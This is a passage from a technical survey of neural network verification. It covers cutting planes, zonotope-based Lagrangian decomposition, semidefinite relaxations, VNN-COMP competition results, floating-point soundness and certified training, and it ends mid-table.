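Suppose a verifier has to prove that the margin in the running example exceeds 0.4, and it splits the second neuron first. The LP bound stays at 0.25 in both cases. The verifier then splits the third neuron in the case z2 ≥ 0, and the bound rises to 1 when z3 ≥ 0. This proves the combination z2 ≥ 0 and z3 ≥ 0, which gives the cut δ2 + δ3 ≤ 1. In the other case, z2 ≤ 0, δ2 is already zero, so the cut only requires δ3 ≤ 1, which always holds. Cuts taken directly from a search tree generally have this defect, because the other branches already contradict one of the splits that produced the cut.

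BICCOS therefore tries to remove splits from the proof. In the example, z3 ≥ 0 alone also gives a bound of 1, so the split on the second neuron is unnecessary and the cut becomes δ3 ≤ 0. This stronger cut sets the third output to zero in the case z2 ≤ 0 and raises the bound there from 0.25 to 0.5, without another split.

In BICCOS, the dual helps to find constraints as well as to use them, because the multipliers help to choose which splits to remove. BICCOS keeps any split with a positive multiplier, because the current bound relies on it. Among splits with a multiplier of zero, it drops a share of those that improved the bound least when the verifier made them, then recomputes the bound. If the proof still succeeds, the verifier has a stronger cut and tries to shorten it further.

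Short combinations give the strongest cuts, so BICCOS explores subproblems with few splits first. Before the main search, it grows several shallow trees with different splits and shares cuts among them. It then keeps the tree it has expanded most often.

The first four rows of the table show the number of properties proved, and the last two show the share of images certified. The upper limit excludes cases with known counterexamples.

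| Test set | No cuts | MIP cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL, 2022 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, 2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 71.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, larger adversarially trained network | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |

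MIP cuts helped on the small OVAL networks but not on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks, which have up to 31.6 million parameters. BICCOS found useful cuts for these larger networks, but it verified only two to six more properties per set and left many undecided. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, its verified accuracy came within one percentage point of the upper bound.

### Larger pieces in the Lagrangian

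The methods so far add explicit inequalities to the relaxation. Jordan and colleagues instead changed how Lagrangian decomposition divides the network. In the original version, the pre-activations of a layer lie in a box, so the layer's minimization separates into one small problem per neuron. The LP relaxation of each small problem is already exact, so by Geoffrion's criterion the dual cannot exceed the single-neuron LP bound.

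Jordan and colleagues replace the box with a zonotope, the set of points c + Et where every entry of t lies in [-1, 1]. The columns of the matrix E describe how the neurons vary together. In the running example, the pre-activations of the first and third neurons can only be (t, -t) with t between -1 and 1. These points form a line segment inside the square that the box allows.

With multipliers (-1, -½, 0), the second neuron contributes a minimum of 0 and the input term is 0.5. If the verifier minimises the terms for the first and third neurons separately, it gets 0 and -1, so the bound is -0.5. If it minimises them together, their sum is relu(t) - relu(-t) - t, which is always zero, so the same multipliers give a bound of 0.5, the exact minimum.

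This gain does come from the dual, because the minimisation over the pair keeps the true ReLUs. Replacing them with triangles would lower the best bound to 0.25 again, even with the zonotope. The gain also depends on which neurons are paired, since grouping the first with the second and leaving the third alone gives only 0.25.

Minimising over a whole layer in this way is equivalent to verifying a network with two layers of weights, which is NP-hard. The ZonoDual algorithm therefore starts with groups of two neurons. The minimum over a two-dimensional zonotope must lie at a corner, at the origin or where the boundary crosses an axis, so the verifier can list the candidates once and compare them at every step. After improving the multipliers, it merges groups in the last layers and solves the larger groups with a MIP solver. In one test on an MNIST network, merging into medium groups took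 1.4 seconds and raised the bound from -16.5 to -11.7. Improving the multipliers for another 50 steps, using the MIP solver on the groups, took over 150 seconds and raised the bound only to -10.95.

On the larger MNIST network, the two-neuron version took 10.9 seconds to bound a single margin, compared with 4.8 seconds for the ordinary linear program. Bounding every neuron in turn took 52 seconds with ZonoDual, including its initial decomposition bounds, and 2,132 seconds with the linear programs.

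The table gives the share of MNIST images certified on three networks and the average time. The figures for CROWN, PRIMA and β-CROWN come from earlier experiments.

| Method | 5 layers of 100 | 8 layers of 200 | Small convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 16.0%, 1 s | 25.9%, 6 s | 15.8%, 3 s |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 19.8%, 7 s | 27.4%, 17 s | 16.6%, 6 s |
| ZonoDual | 28.5%, 24 s | 29.7%, 26 s | 52.6%, 38 s |
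| PRIMA | 51.0%, 159 s | 62.4%, 395 s | 59.8%, 42 s |
| β-CROWN | 69.9%, 102 s | 73.5%, 95 s | 72.7%, 7 s |

Larger pieces helped greatly on the convolutional network but only slightly on the eight-layer one. PRIMA, which uses explicit constraints, certified more images on all three networks but took much longer on the fully connected ones. β-CROWN certified the most images because it also splits neurons, even though its relaxation is the loosest of the last three methods. ZonoDual could serve as the bounding method in a similar search, but Jordan and colleagues were unsure it would outperform β-CROWN, because such a search may have to bound millions of subproblems.

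## 2018 to 2026: quadratic constraints and semidefinite bounds

A verifier that relies on linear constraints on several neurons at once has to search for the useful ones. Quadratic equations link neurons without this search. They describe every ReLU exactly, and weighting them with Lagrange multipliers adds products of different neurons' values to the function being minimised. The minimum then depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix with a row for every neuron, so these bounds are slow to compute.

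### The ReLU as a quadratic equation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, wrote y = relu(z) as three conditions:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y(y - z) = 0

The equation allows only y = 0 and y = z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. The limits l ≤ x ≤ u on an input can also be written as a quadratic constraint, (x - l)(x - u) ≤ 0. This reformulation is exact, so the problem is as hard as before.

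A small network from the same paper illustrates the effect of multipliers on these constraints. It has two inputs between -1 and 1 and two neurons with pre-activations z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2. The margin is -y1 - y2, where y1 and y2 are the neurons' outputs, and its true minimum is -2. Each pre-activation lies in [-2, 2], so the triangle relaxation allows each output to be as large as 1 + z/2. The single-neuron LP bound is therefore -3, attained at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where both outputs are 1.5.

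Now put a multiplier of 1 on each ReLU equation, 1 on x1² ≤ 1 and ½ on x2² ≤ 1. The Lagrangian is

-y1 - y2 + y1(y1 - x1 - x2) + y2(y2 - x1 + x2) + (x1² - 1) + ½(x2² - 1),

which equals

(x1 - ½(y1 + y2))² + ½(x2 - (y1 - y2))² + (½(y1 + y2) - 1)² - 2.5.

A square is never negative, so -2.5 is a valid lower bound, already better than the LP's. The squares contain both outputs, whereas the triangle relaxation limits each output using only its own pre-activation.

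Other multipliers may give a quadratic function whose matrix of second-order coefficients has a negative eigenvalue. The function then falls without limit along the corresponding eigenvector, and the bound is minus infinity. The search for the best multipliers must therefore keep the smallest eigenvalue at zero or above. This makes it a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. In this example, the best multipliers give a bound of -1 - √2, or about -2.41.

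### The semidefinite program of 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues stated the same relaxation in terms of the network's variables. Their vector v lists the number 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs. The matrix P = vvᵀ contains every variable and every product of two variables, so the quadratic constraints are linear in its entries. P has rank one and no negative eigenvalues. The SDP drops the rank condition, which is the only non-convex one, and keeps the eigenvalue condition.

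Without the rank condition, the matrix entry for a variable's square can be larger than the actual square. Let Z be the matrix's value for z². The constraints then allow an output of up to ½(z + √Z), which equals relu(z) when Z = z². A neuron can therefore exceed its true output only if Z is larger than z², and neurons that share inputs also share a limit on this excess. In the two-input network, the values for z1² and z2² add up to twice the sum of those for x1² and x2², so their total is at most 4. The LP's outputs of 1.5 would require a value of 4 for each neuron, or 8 in total.

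This coupling doesn't always help. For one neuron with limits l and u, the largest allowed output is ½(z + √((l + u)z - lu)). This curve lies above the top side of the triangle unless l = -u, when the two coincide. In the running example the SDP gives 0.25, the same as the LP bound, because only the third neuron benefits from a larger value for x² and the other two don't restrict it.

The SDP's advantage over the LP can be large when many neurons share many inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues compared upper bounds on the sum of the outputs of m neurons with d inputs between -1 and 1, where every weight is chosen at random as 1 or -1. The LP bound is at least md/2, while the SDP bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the ratio of the LP bound to the SDP bound grows at least as fast as √d.

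They tested the method on three fully connected MNIST networks with ε = 0.1. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images on which an attack succeeded and the share that each method failed to certify. The gradient bound comes from an earlier paper by the same group and applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

| Training | Attack | SDP | LP | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
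| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Adversarial | 9% | 18% | 100% | n/a |

The SDP gave useful certificates for all three networks, although none had been trained for it. When a network had been trained on a particular bound, the SDP improved on that bound. The LP certified no images on the adversarially trained network, but a later test with an LP certified 26.6% there, so the triangle relaxation alone does not explain the total failure. For that network, Raghunathan and colleagues used interval limits on the hidden neurons in both programs. The SDP also depends on such limits, which restrict the matrix entries that represent squares. Without them, it failed on more than 90% of the images.

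Each image took about 25 minutes with the SDP and 5 with the LP on a four-core processor. The running time of interior-point methods, the standard solvers for SDPs, grows as the sixth power of the number of neurons and their memory use as the fourth, so a network with 10,000 neurons would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

### A smallest eigenvalue from network passes

In 2020, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, avoided storing the matrix by working only with multipliers. Their method, SDP-FO, first rescales the N inputs and neuron outputs so that each lies in [-1, 1]. For any non-negative multipliers, the Lagrangian is a quadratic function

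c + gᵀx + ½xᵀHx = c + ½vᵀMv,

where x now contains all N variables, v is x with an extra first entry of 1, and M contains g and H. The multipliers determine c, g and H.

Dathathri and colleagues add non-negative multipliers κ for the redundant constraints vᵢ² ≤ 1. Let θ be the smallest eigenvalue of M + diag(κ), where diag(κ) is the matrix with κ on its diagonal. The bound follows in two steps:

1. Any vector v satisfies vᵀ(M + diag(κ))v ≥ θ‖v‖₂², and here ‖v‖₂² is at most N + 1.
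2. The added term Σκᵢvᵢ² is at most Σκᵢ, so subtracting it lowers the bound by at most ½Σκᵢ.

The margin is therefore at least

c - ½Σκᵢ + ½(N + 1)·min(0, θ).

A negative eigenvalue now lowers the bound by a finite amount instead of making it useless. Every non-negative choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. If the multipliers on the quadratic constraints are all zero, the Lagrangian is linear, and the best κ gives c - Σ|gᵢ|, its exact minimum over the box. The search starts from that case, and the best bound it can reach is the optimum of Raghunathan's SDP.

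The solver improves the multipliers using an eigenvector for θ, which it finds by the Lanczos method. This method only requires multiplying M by a series of vectors. Since M consists of derivatives of the Lagrangian, standard deep-learning software can compute each product with a few forward and backward passes through the network. Memory use then grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

The Lanczos method can overestimate the smallest eigenvalue, which would make the bound invalid. The verifier therefore computes the final bound with an exact eigenvalue decomposition. On a large convolutional network, the decomposition took 5 minutes, while each Lanczos step took 0.2 seconds.

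The tests used networks that had not been trained for verification. The table gives the share of 500 test images certified on five of these networks.

| Network and training | ε | LP | SDP-FO | Upper limit from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial | 0.1 | 26.6% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.4% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| MNIST, fully connected, ordinary | 0.05 | 1.8% | 28.0% | 46.6% |
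| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional, mixed | 2/255 | 5.8% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, adversarial | 2/255 | 2.2% | 32.8% | 64.0% |

The 2018 SDP had certified 82% of images on the network in the first row. Dathathri and colleagues use the same relaxation and attribute the improvement to intermediate bounds from CROWN instead of intervals.

On another adversarially trained MNIST network, SDP-FO certified 79.2% of images. This is apparently the two-hidden-layer network that Salman and colleagues tested, on which the mixed-integer solver certified 66%. Dathathri and colleagues list 34.4% for that solver, but this figure matches its error rate rather than the share of images it certified.

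SDP-FO took up to 15 minutes per problem on the fully connected networks and up to 3 hours on the convolutional ones, using one GPU. Its bounds also became looser as networks grew. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, which has only about 20,000 neurons, SDP-FO failed to certify half of the images that resisted the attack. β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound method, soon certified more images on what appear to be the same two CIFAR-10 networks, in less than a minute per image on average.

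SDP-FO can also bound quadratic properties directly, which linear programs cannot do without a further relaxation. Dathathri and colleagues used it to bound the squared error of a network that reconstructs digit images from a short code when an attacker changes the code. They certified perturbations about 50 times as large as those certified with interval bounds, which are a weak baseline.

### Multipliers that are functions

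An ordinary multiplier puts a linear price on the violation of an equation. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, replaced it with an arbitrary function. Consider a network with layers y₁ = F₁(x) and y₂ = F₂(y₁) and margin c(y₂). For any functions λ₁ and λ₂,

c(y₂) = [c(y₂) - λ₂(y₂)] + [λ₂(F₂(y₁)) - λ₁(y₁)] + λ₁(F₁(x)),

because the added terms cancel. Minimising the three parts separately over their own ranges gives a valid lower bound. If λ₂ = c and λ₁(y₁) = c(F₂(y₁)), both brackets are zero and the last part is the original problem. The best functions therefore give the exact answer, but finding the minimum is then as hard as exact verification.

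Berrada and colleagues show that linear functions give the 2018 dual of Dvijotham and colleagues. Quadratic functions, with a particular grouping of layers, give the dual of Raghunathan's SDP.

In the running example, take the pre-activations as the first layer and use the function

λ(z) = z1 + ½z2 - a(z1 + z3)², with a > 0.

On the real network z3 = -z1, so the quadratic term vanishes and λ equals ½ for every input. When the verifier minimises the margin minus λ over the box of pre-activations, the quadratic term penalises any difference between z3 and -z1. The minimum is -1/(4a) for a ≥ ½, so a = 10 gives a bound of ½ - 1/40 = 0.475, whereas linear functions give at most 0.25. To obtain the 0.475 bound, the verifier has to minimise over the first and third neurons together.

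The method is mainly for verifying networks with random parts. A Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a probability distribution, and a dropout network switches off random neurons. For a random layer, the verifier replaces λ₂(F₂(y₁)) with its average over the randomness. The result bounds an average output, such as the expected probability of a class.

On a Bayesian MNIST network with 512 hidden neurons and ε = 0.025, the share of images certified rose from 60.2% with bound propagation to 74.6%, and the time per image from 16 seconds to about 540 seconds.

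Another test used a detector meant to recognise images from outside the training classes, even after an attacker changes them. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks such an image as more unusual than an ordinary one. For a large dropout network, bound propagation guaranteed an AUC of at least 0% and the new method at least 29.5%, while an attack showed that the true value was at most 67.4%. The new guarantee was still weak, since random guessing gives 50%.

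Both results used linear multipliers. Adding an exponential term to the multipliers helped when the input contained random noise with an unknown distribution but limited tails, because the average of an exponential depends on the tails as well as the mean, while the average of a linear function depends only on the mean. In a test with this kind of noise, Berrada and colleagues guaranteed an AUC of 5.6% with linear multipliers and 23.2% with the exponential added, which took about 11% more computing time.

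### One multiplier for a Euclidean ball

Bound propagation is much looser when the attacker's change to the input is limited in Euclidean length, ‖x - x̂‖₂ ≤ ρ. It can minimise its final linear function exactly over this ball, but it computes the linear bounds on the ReLUs from separate limits on each neuron. These limits form a box around the ball, and with n coordinates the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

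*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a ball containing a layer's pre-activations z to improve the constant term of the propagated linear bound. The ball has centre ẑ and radius ρ, and the backward pass has put coefficients a on the layer's outputs. Ordinary propagation supplies the coefficients g of a linear lower bound gᵀz + h on aᵀrelu(z). The largest valid h is the minimum of aᵀrelu(z) - gᵀz over the ball.

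Chiu and colleagues bound this minimum with an SDP and simplify its dual until one free number, λ > 0, remains. The same formula follows from putting the multiplier λ/2 on the constraint ‖z - ẑ‖₂² ≤ ρ². The Lagrangian then splits into one problem per neuron, quadratic on each side of zero. Solving these gives

h = -½(λ(ρ² - ‖ẑ‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ),

where φᵢ is the smallest of aᵢ - gᵢ - λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ and 0.

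Any positive λ is valid, and gradient steps can optimise it together with the slopes. Each layer needs only one λ, while an ordinary SDP has on the order of n² variables for a layer of n neurons.

For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives h = -ρ‖φ‖₂, with φᵢ now the smallest of aᵢ - gᵢ, gᵢ and 0. Chiu and colleagues prove that no larger constant is valid in this case. The box gives -ρ‖φ‖₁ for the same g. The 1-norm is at most √n times the 2-norm, so the ball improves the constant by at most a factor of √n. For the margin -relu(x1) - relu(x2) on the unit disc, both usual coefficients are -½. The box gives h = -1 and a final bound of -1.71, while the ball gives h = -0.71 and a final bound of -1.41, which is the true minimum.

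In deeper networks, the verifier also needs a ball for each hidden layer. The ReLU never increases distances, so each layer multiplies the radius by at most the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The method works best when these factors are small, and Chiu and colleagues retrained all their test networks to keep them small.

The table gives the share of 200 images certified on each of four networks. The stretch bound multiplies the layers' stretch factors to limit how far the output can move.

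| Network | Neurons | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Stretch bound | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.5% | 41% | 29% | 32.5% | 54% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,858 | 0% | 0% | 77% | 79.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 9,838 | 22.5% | 31% | 39.5% | 46% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 65,546 | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

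On the largest network, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, while GCP-CROWN took 286 seconds and certified far fewer images. Comparing SDP-CROWN with the stretch bound shows how much the special training contributed. On the large MNIST network, the simple stretch bound certified 77% of images in about a second, and SDP-CROWN added only 2.5 percentage points. SDP-CROWN's gain was much greater on the large CIFAR-10 network.

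The new bound also does not replace a full SDP where one is feasible. On the smallest network, a full SDP solver certified 53% of the images, almost the upper limit, but took 0.3 hours per image. Chiu and colleagues could not run it on the other networks.

### Requiring products to be non-negative

Raghunathan's SDP leaves a gap in the running example because its matrix can contain a negative entry for the product of two ReLU outputs, even though that product can never be negative. At the SDP's optimum of 0.25, the outputs are y1 = 0.5, y2 = 0 and y3 = 0.25, but the entry for y1y3 is -0.25.

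A doubly non-negative relaxation forbids this. It describes each neuron by two non-negative numbers, its output y and the difference q = y - z, and requires all products of these numbers to be non-negative. In the running example, let d = x - y1 + y3. This equals both y3 - q1 and q3 - y1, so

d² = (y3 - q1)(q3 - y1) = -(y1y3 + q1q3),

since the ReLU equations make y1q1 and y3q3 zero. The right side cannot be positive, and the eigenvalue condition prevents d² from being negative. Hence d = 0, which is the joint constraint y1 - y3 = x that gave the exact bound of 0.5 in the linear program. Here the relaxation contains it automatically.

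In 2022, Brown and colleagues gave an exact convex formulation of ReLU verification. It requires its matrix variable to have the form BBᵀ, where B has no negative entries, and checking this condition is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative relaxation requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. The resulting SDP is too large for interior-point methods except on small networks.

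Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, try to solve the semidefinite program faster by writing its matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. This leaves far fewer variables, but the problem is no longer convex, so the value at a local minimum is not necessarily a valid lower bound. The verifier has to prove that the minimum is global by finding multipliers for which a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The non-negativity constraints usually allow many sets of multipliers at the same point, and the set returned by the solver may fail the test even when another would pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the set that makes the matrix's smallest eigenvalue as large as possible.

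The first test used 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. The new method matched the exact minimum in 95% of cases, while the ordinary SDP left significant gaps. On wider and deeper random networks, where the ordinary SDP became looser, the two-column method found the optimum of the doubly non-negative relaxation in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. That relaxation was exact in all but two cases.

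Zhang and colleagues compared running times on networks with k hidden layers of k neurons, all weights equal to 1 and a single fixed input. The two-column method was slower than the interior-point solver on the smallest networks, but its time grew roughly linearly with k. The interior-point solver's time rose much faster, and the solver ran out of memory at k = 11 (121 hidden neurons).

These times exclude the search for a certificate, which Zhang and colleagues still run with an interior-point method on an SDP as large as the original. Without a faster search, the method cannot certify larger networks than the relaxation it speeds up can. The researchers also have not tested whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on trained networks.

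## 2021 to 2026: what competitions show about cost and tightness

Most of the results so far come from the developers of the methods, who chose the networks, the time limits and often the hardware. Each year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs many verifiers on a shared set of problems. The first competition was friendly and had no ranking, according to SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that took part. Zhou and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN, the verifier built around β-CROWN, won every year from 2021 to 2025. It won again in July 2026.

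### Rules and scoring

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that have changed little since 2024. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits total at most six hours, enough for 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. Benchmarks enter the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for them, and the rest form an extended track.

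The organisers run every tool on Amazon's cloud. Each team chooses one of three machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The other two each have a GPU, one with 8 virtual processors and one with 32. Teams must choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test instances.

A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which cancels 15 correct ones, and a timeout earns nothing. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, and the others receive proportionally fewer. Speed within the time limit earns no bonus.

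If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must provide it. A wrong proof can still go unnoticed when no tool finds a counterexample, so some benchmarks have known answers. SAT ReLU encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks, using constructions inspired by Katz and colleagues. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that gradient attacks rarely find. In 2025 all its instances had counterexamples, so any reported proof indicated a bug.

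### Results in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 13 tools from 11 teams, with 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table gives regular-track scores for eight of the tools. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which describe the values a layer can take with linear inequalities, and compute bounds by linear programming.

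| Verifier | How it computes bounds | 2025, out of 1,600 | 2026, out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Optimised propagation with split multipliers and cuts | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | Propagation with optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming | not entered | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | Abstraction of the network, with an LP solver | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
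| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | Propagation with optimised slopes and split multipliers | not entered | 1,000.5 |
| nnenum | Star sets and zonotopes | 740.3 | 489.3 |

α,β-CROWN also scored the maximum of 600 on the extended track in 2026. The organisers concluded in both years that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound.

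Vibecheck solved 3,108 regular instances in its first year, close to the 3,164 solved by the winner, α,β-CROWN. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Most of its components are published techniques, so a new team can now assemble a strong verifier quickly.

### What became of the dual solvers

Stand-alone dual solvers took part in the early competitions. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists eight tools, and none of them is built mainly around such a solver. None of the entrants in 2025 and 2026 is either.

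Bound propagation still uses Lagrange multipliers. α,β-CROWN uses them for split constraints and cuts, and Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, implements the same propagation methods. Their continued use is consistent with β-CROWN's faster results on the OVAL properties.

### What a ranking can show

Competition scores compare whole programs, including much that has little to do with bounds. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 regular instances, 1,182 of them by finding a counterexample. A good attack can find counterexamples without computing any lower bound.

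SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry by Konstantin Kaulen, gives some idea of how much the more advanced techniques add. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then propagation with optimised slopes, and if none of them settles the property, it stops without branching. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982.

The difference in the number of proofs depends on more than branching and cuts. SuperSimple ran without a GPU and has results for only 17 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Some benchmark designers had also removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove, which makes simple bounds look weaker than they would on a random sample.

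The choice of benchmarks matters in other ways too. At least seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came from the α,β-CROWN team, although participants voted on which to include. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. This makes verification harder because relaxing neurons separately loses the connections between them, as in the running example. Results on such a benchmark therefore depend on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes.

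A tool's rank can change a lot from year to year. NeuralSAT came last of eight in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. The reports for 2025 and 2026 list the same version of its code, yet its number of incorrect results rose from 5 to 94. If the listing is right, new benchmarks, new rivals and changed rules caused its drop from second to fourth.

A total score also doesn't show which instances each tool solved. In a 2024 study, Matthias König and colleagues found that leading verifiers solve different instances and none is best on all. Two tools with equal scores may therefore be more useful together than either alone.

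Branching can change the results even when the bounding method stays the same. Davis (2026) added lookahead, which tries possible splits before choosing one, to Marabou and α,β-CROWN, and reports consistent speedups in both. Filtered smart branching, which De Palma and colleagues introduced, is a special case of this strategy.

A test that measures the effect of the bound has to change the bounding step and keep the rest of the verifier the same. The tests of BICCOS with and without cuts came close to this. The α,β-CROWN team reports that clipping reduced problem size and running time by over 50% in verifying the stability of neural network controllers. These are developers' own results, but they isolate the effect of the bound better than a competition ranking does.

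### The cost of each bound

The table compares the main kinds of bound for a network with m layers of n neurons, or N neurons in total. The last column gives the largest network in the competitions or in the tests from 2025 and 2026 described earlier.

| Bound | Operations for one margin | Memory | GPU | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | About two evaluations of the network | Two numbers per neuron | Yes | 68 million parameters (Agate) |
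| One-pass propagation | Order mn², plus order m²n³ for intermediate bounds | Order n² coefficients while bounding a layer | Yes | 138 million parameters (PyRAT) |
| Optimised propagation | One pass for each gradient step, often 20 to 100 steps | As for one pass, plus slopes and values stored for gradients | Yes | 138 million parameters (α,β-CROWN) |
| Single-neuron LP | One linear program, plus two per neuron if it also computes intermediate bounds | All weights and triangle constraints | Rarely | 138 million parameters (nnenum) |
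| Multi-neuron constraints | As for optimised propagation, plus the search for constraints | Extra coefficients and a multiplier for each constraint | Yes, in a backward pass | 31.6 million parameters (BICCOS) |
| Full semidefinite program | Order N⁶ with interior-point methods | Order N⁴ with interior-point methods | Only with other solvers | 994 neurons |
| SDP-CROWN | As for optimised propagation | One extra multiplier per layer | Yes | 65,546 neurons |

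The competition entries in the last column show what a tool attempted, which may be more than it solved. The four largest figures are also weak evidence of tightness. The network with 138 million parameters is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 150,528 input values. Some of its properties let the attacker change only one pixel, which usually leaves far fewer neurons unstable than a change to the whole image. α,β-CROWN must have solved part of this benchmark in 2026, because it lost only 56 points across the regular track.

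Most of the methods up to multi-neuron constraints can run as matrix products on a GPU, and the tighter ones mainly add more passes. Linear programs and full semidefinite programs need solvers that are much harder to run in parallel. This helps explain why the leading tools use optimised propagation for most of their bounds and call an LP or mixed-integer solver only for certain problems.

### Rounding errors

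The theorems about these bounds assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven decimal digits, 100,000,000 - 100,000,001 gives 0 instead of -1. A verifier adds many products in each layer, and the rounding errors can push a computed lower bound slightly above the true minimum. If the computed bound is barely positive, the property may still be false.

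A verifier is sound in floating point if its bounds remain valid despite rounding. It can do this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or by calculating a limit on the total error and subtracting it from the result. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on a CPU.

Duality offers another solution, because a proof by multipliers is easy to check exactly. In the running example, four inequalities are enough:

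- y1 ≥ x, with weight 1
- y2 ≥ 1 - 2x, with weight ¾
- y2 ≥ 0, with weight ¼
- -y3 ≥ -½(1 - x), with weight 1

Their weighted sum is y1 + y2 - y3 ≥ ¼. A checker can confirm this with fractions, regardless of how the verifier found the weights. If rounding turned ¾ into 0.7500001, the checker could use that number and give the remaining weight, 0.2499999, to the third inequality. The exact bound over the input range would then be 0.2499999, which still proves the property. By weak duality, a bound computed from slightly wrong multipliers may be looser but is still valid, as long as the checker evaluates the final sum exactly.

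The verifier *ny* works in this way. According to documentation from its developer, alabsystems, it recomputes CROWN's bound in exact fractions and writes the multipliers to a file as a certificate for an external checker. It can do this for fully connected ReLU networks with up to 8,192 hidden neurons. The program is still at an early stage, and it turns these certificates off in competitions to verify more instances.

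Rounding also affects the network itself. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of scores, one accepting only exact violations and the other allowing an error of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect results rose from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV, because once a counterexample was accepted, any other tool's proof of the same property counted as an error. α,β-CROWN's score rose to 1,600, meaning no tool beat it on any regular benchmark.

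Ladner and colleagues explain that such a tolerance changes the problem, because a property that holds exactly may fail once its constraints are loosened. In 2026 the organisers therefore required every counterexample to lie exactly inside the input region. If a counterexample's output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but other tools were not penalised for claiming a proof. The organisers evaluated the outputs with one fixed version of the software, which makes the verdicts reproducible, although the reference output is still a rounded calculation.

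External solvers can also cause errors. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou had given unsound answers on small vision transformers. Marabou had passed these problems to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

### Training with loose bounds

Training on interval bounds, the loosest in the table, has often produced networks with higher certified accuracy than training on tighter relaxations, as Gowal and colleagues found in 2018.

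In 2022 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues proposed an explanation. Training changes the weights in small steps, so it matters whether the bound changes smoothly with the weights and how complicated that dependence is. CROWN's rule for the lower slope can make the bound jump. For example, if the margin is relu(z) with z between -1 and u, CROWN uses slope 0 when u = 0.99, which gives a lower bound of 0, but slope 1 when u = 1.01, which gives -1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore cause a large jump in the training loss, even though the true minimum and the interval bound stay at 0.

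Recent methods use loose bounds for training and tight ones for verification. MTL-IBP (De Palma et al., 2024) combines the loss on adversarial examples with the loss on interval bounds. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
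|---|---|---|---|---|
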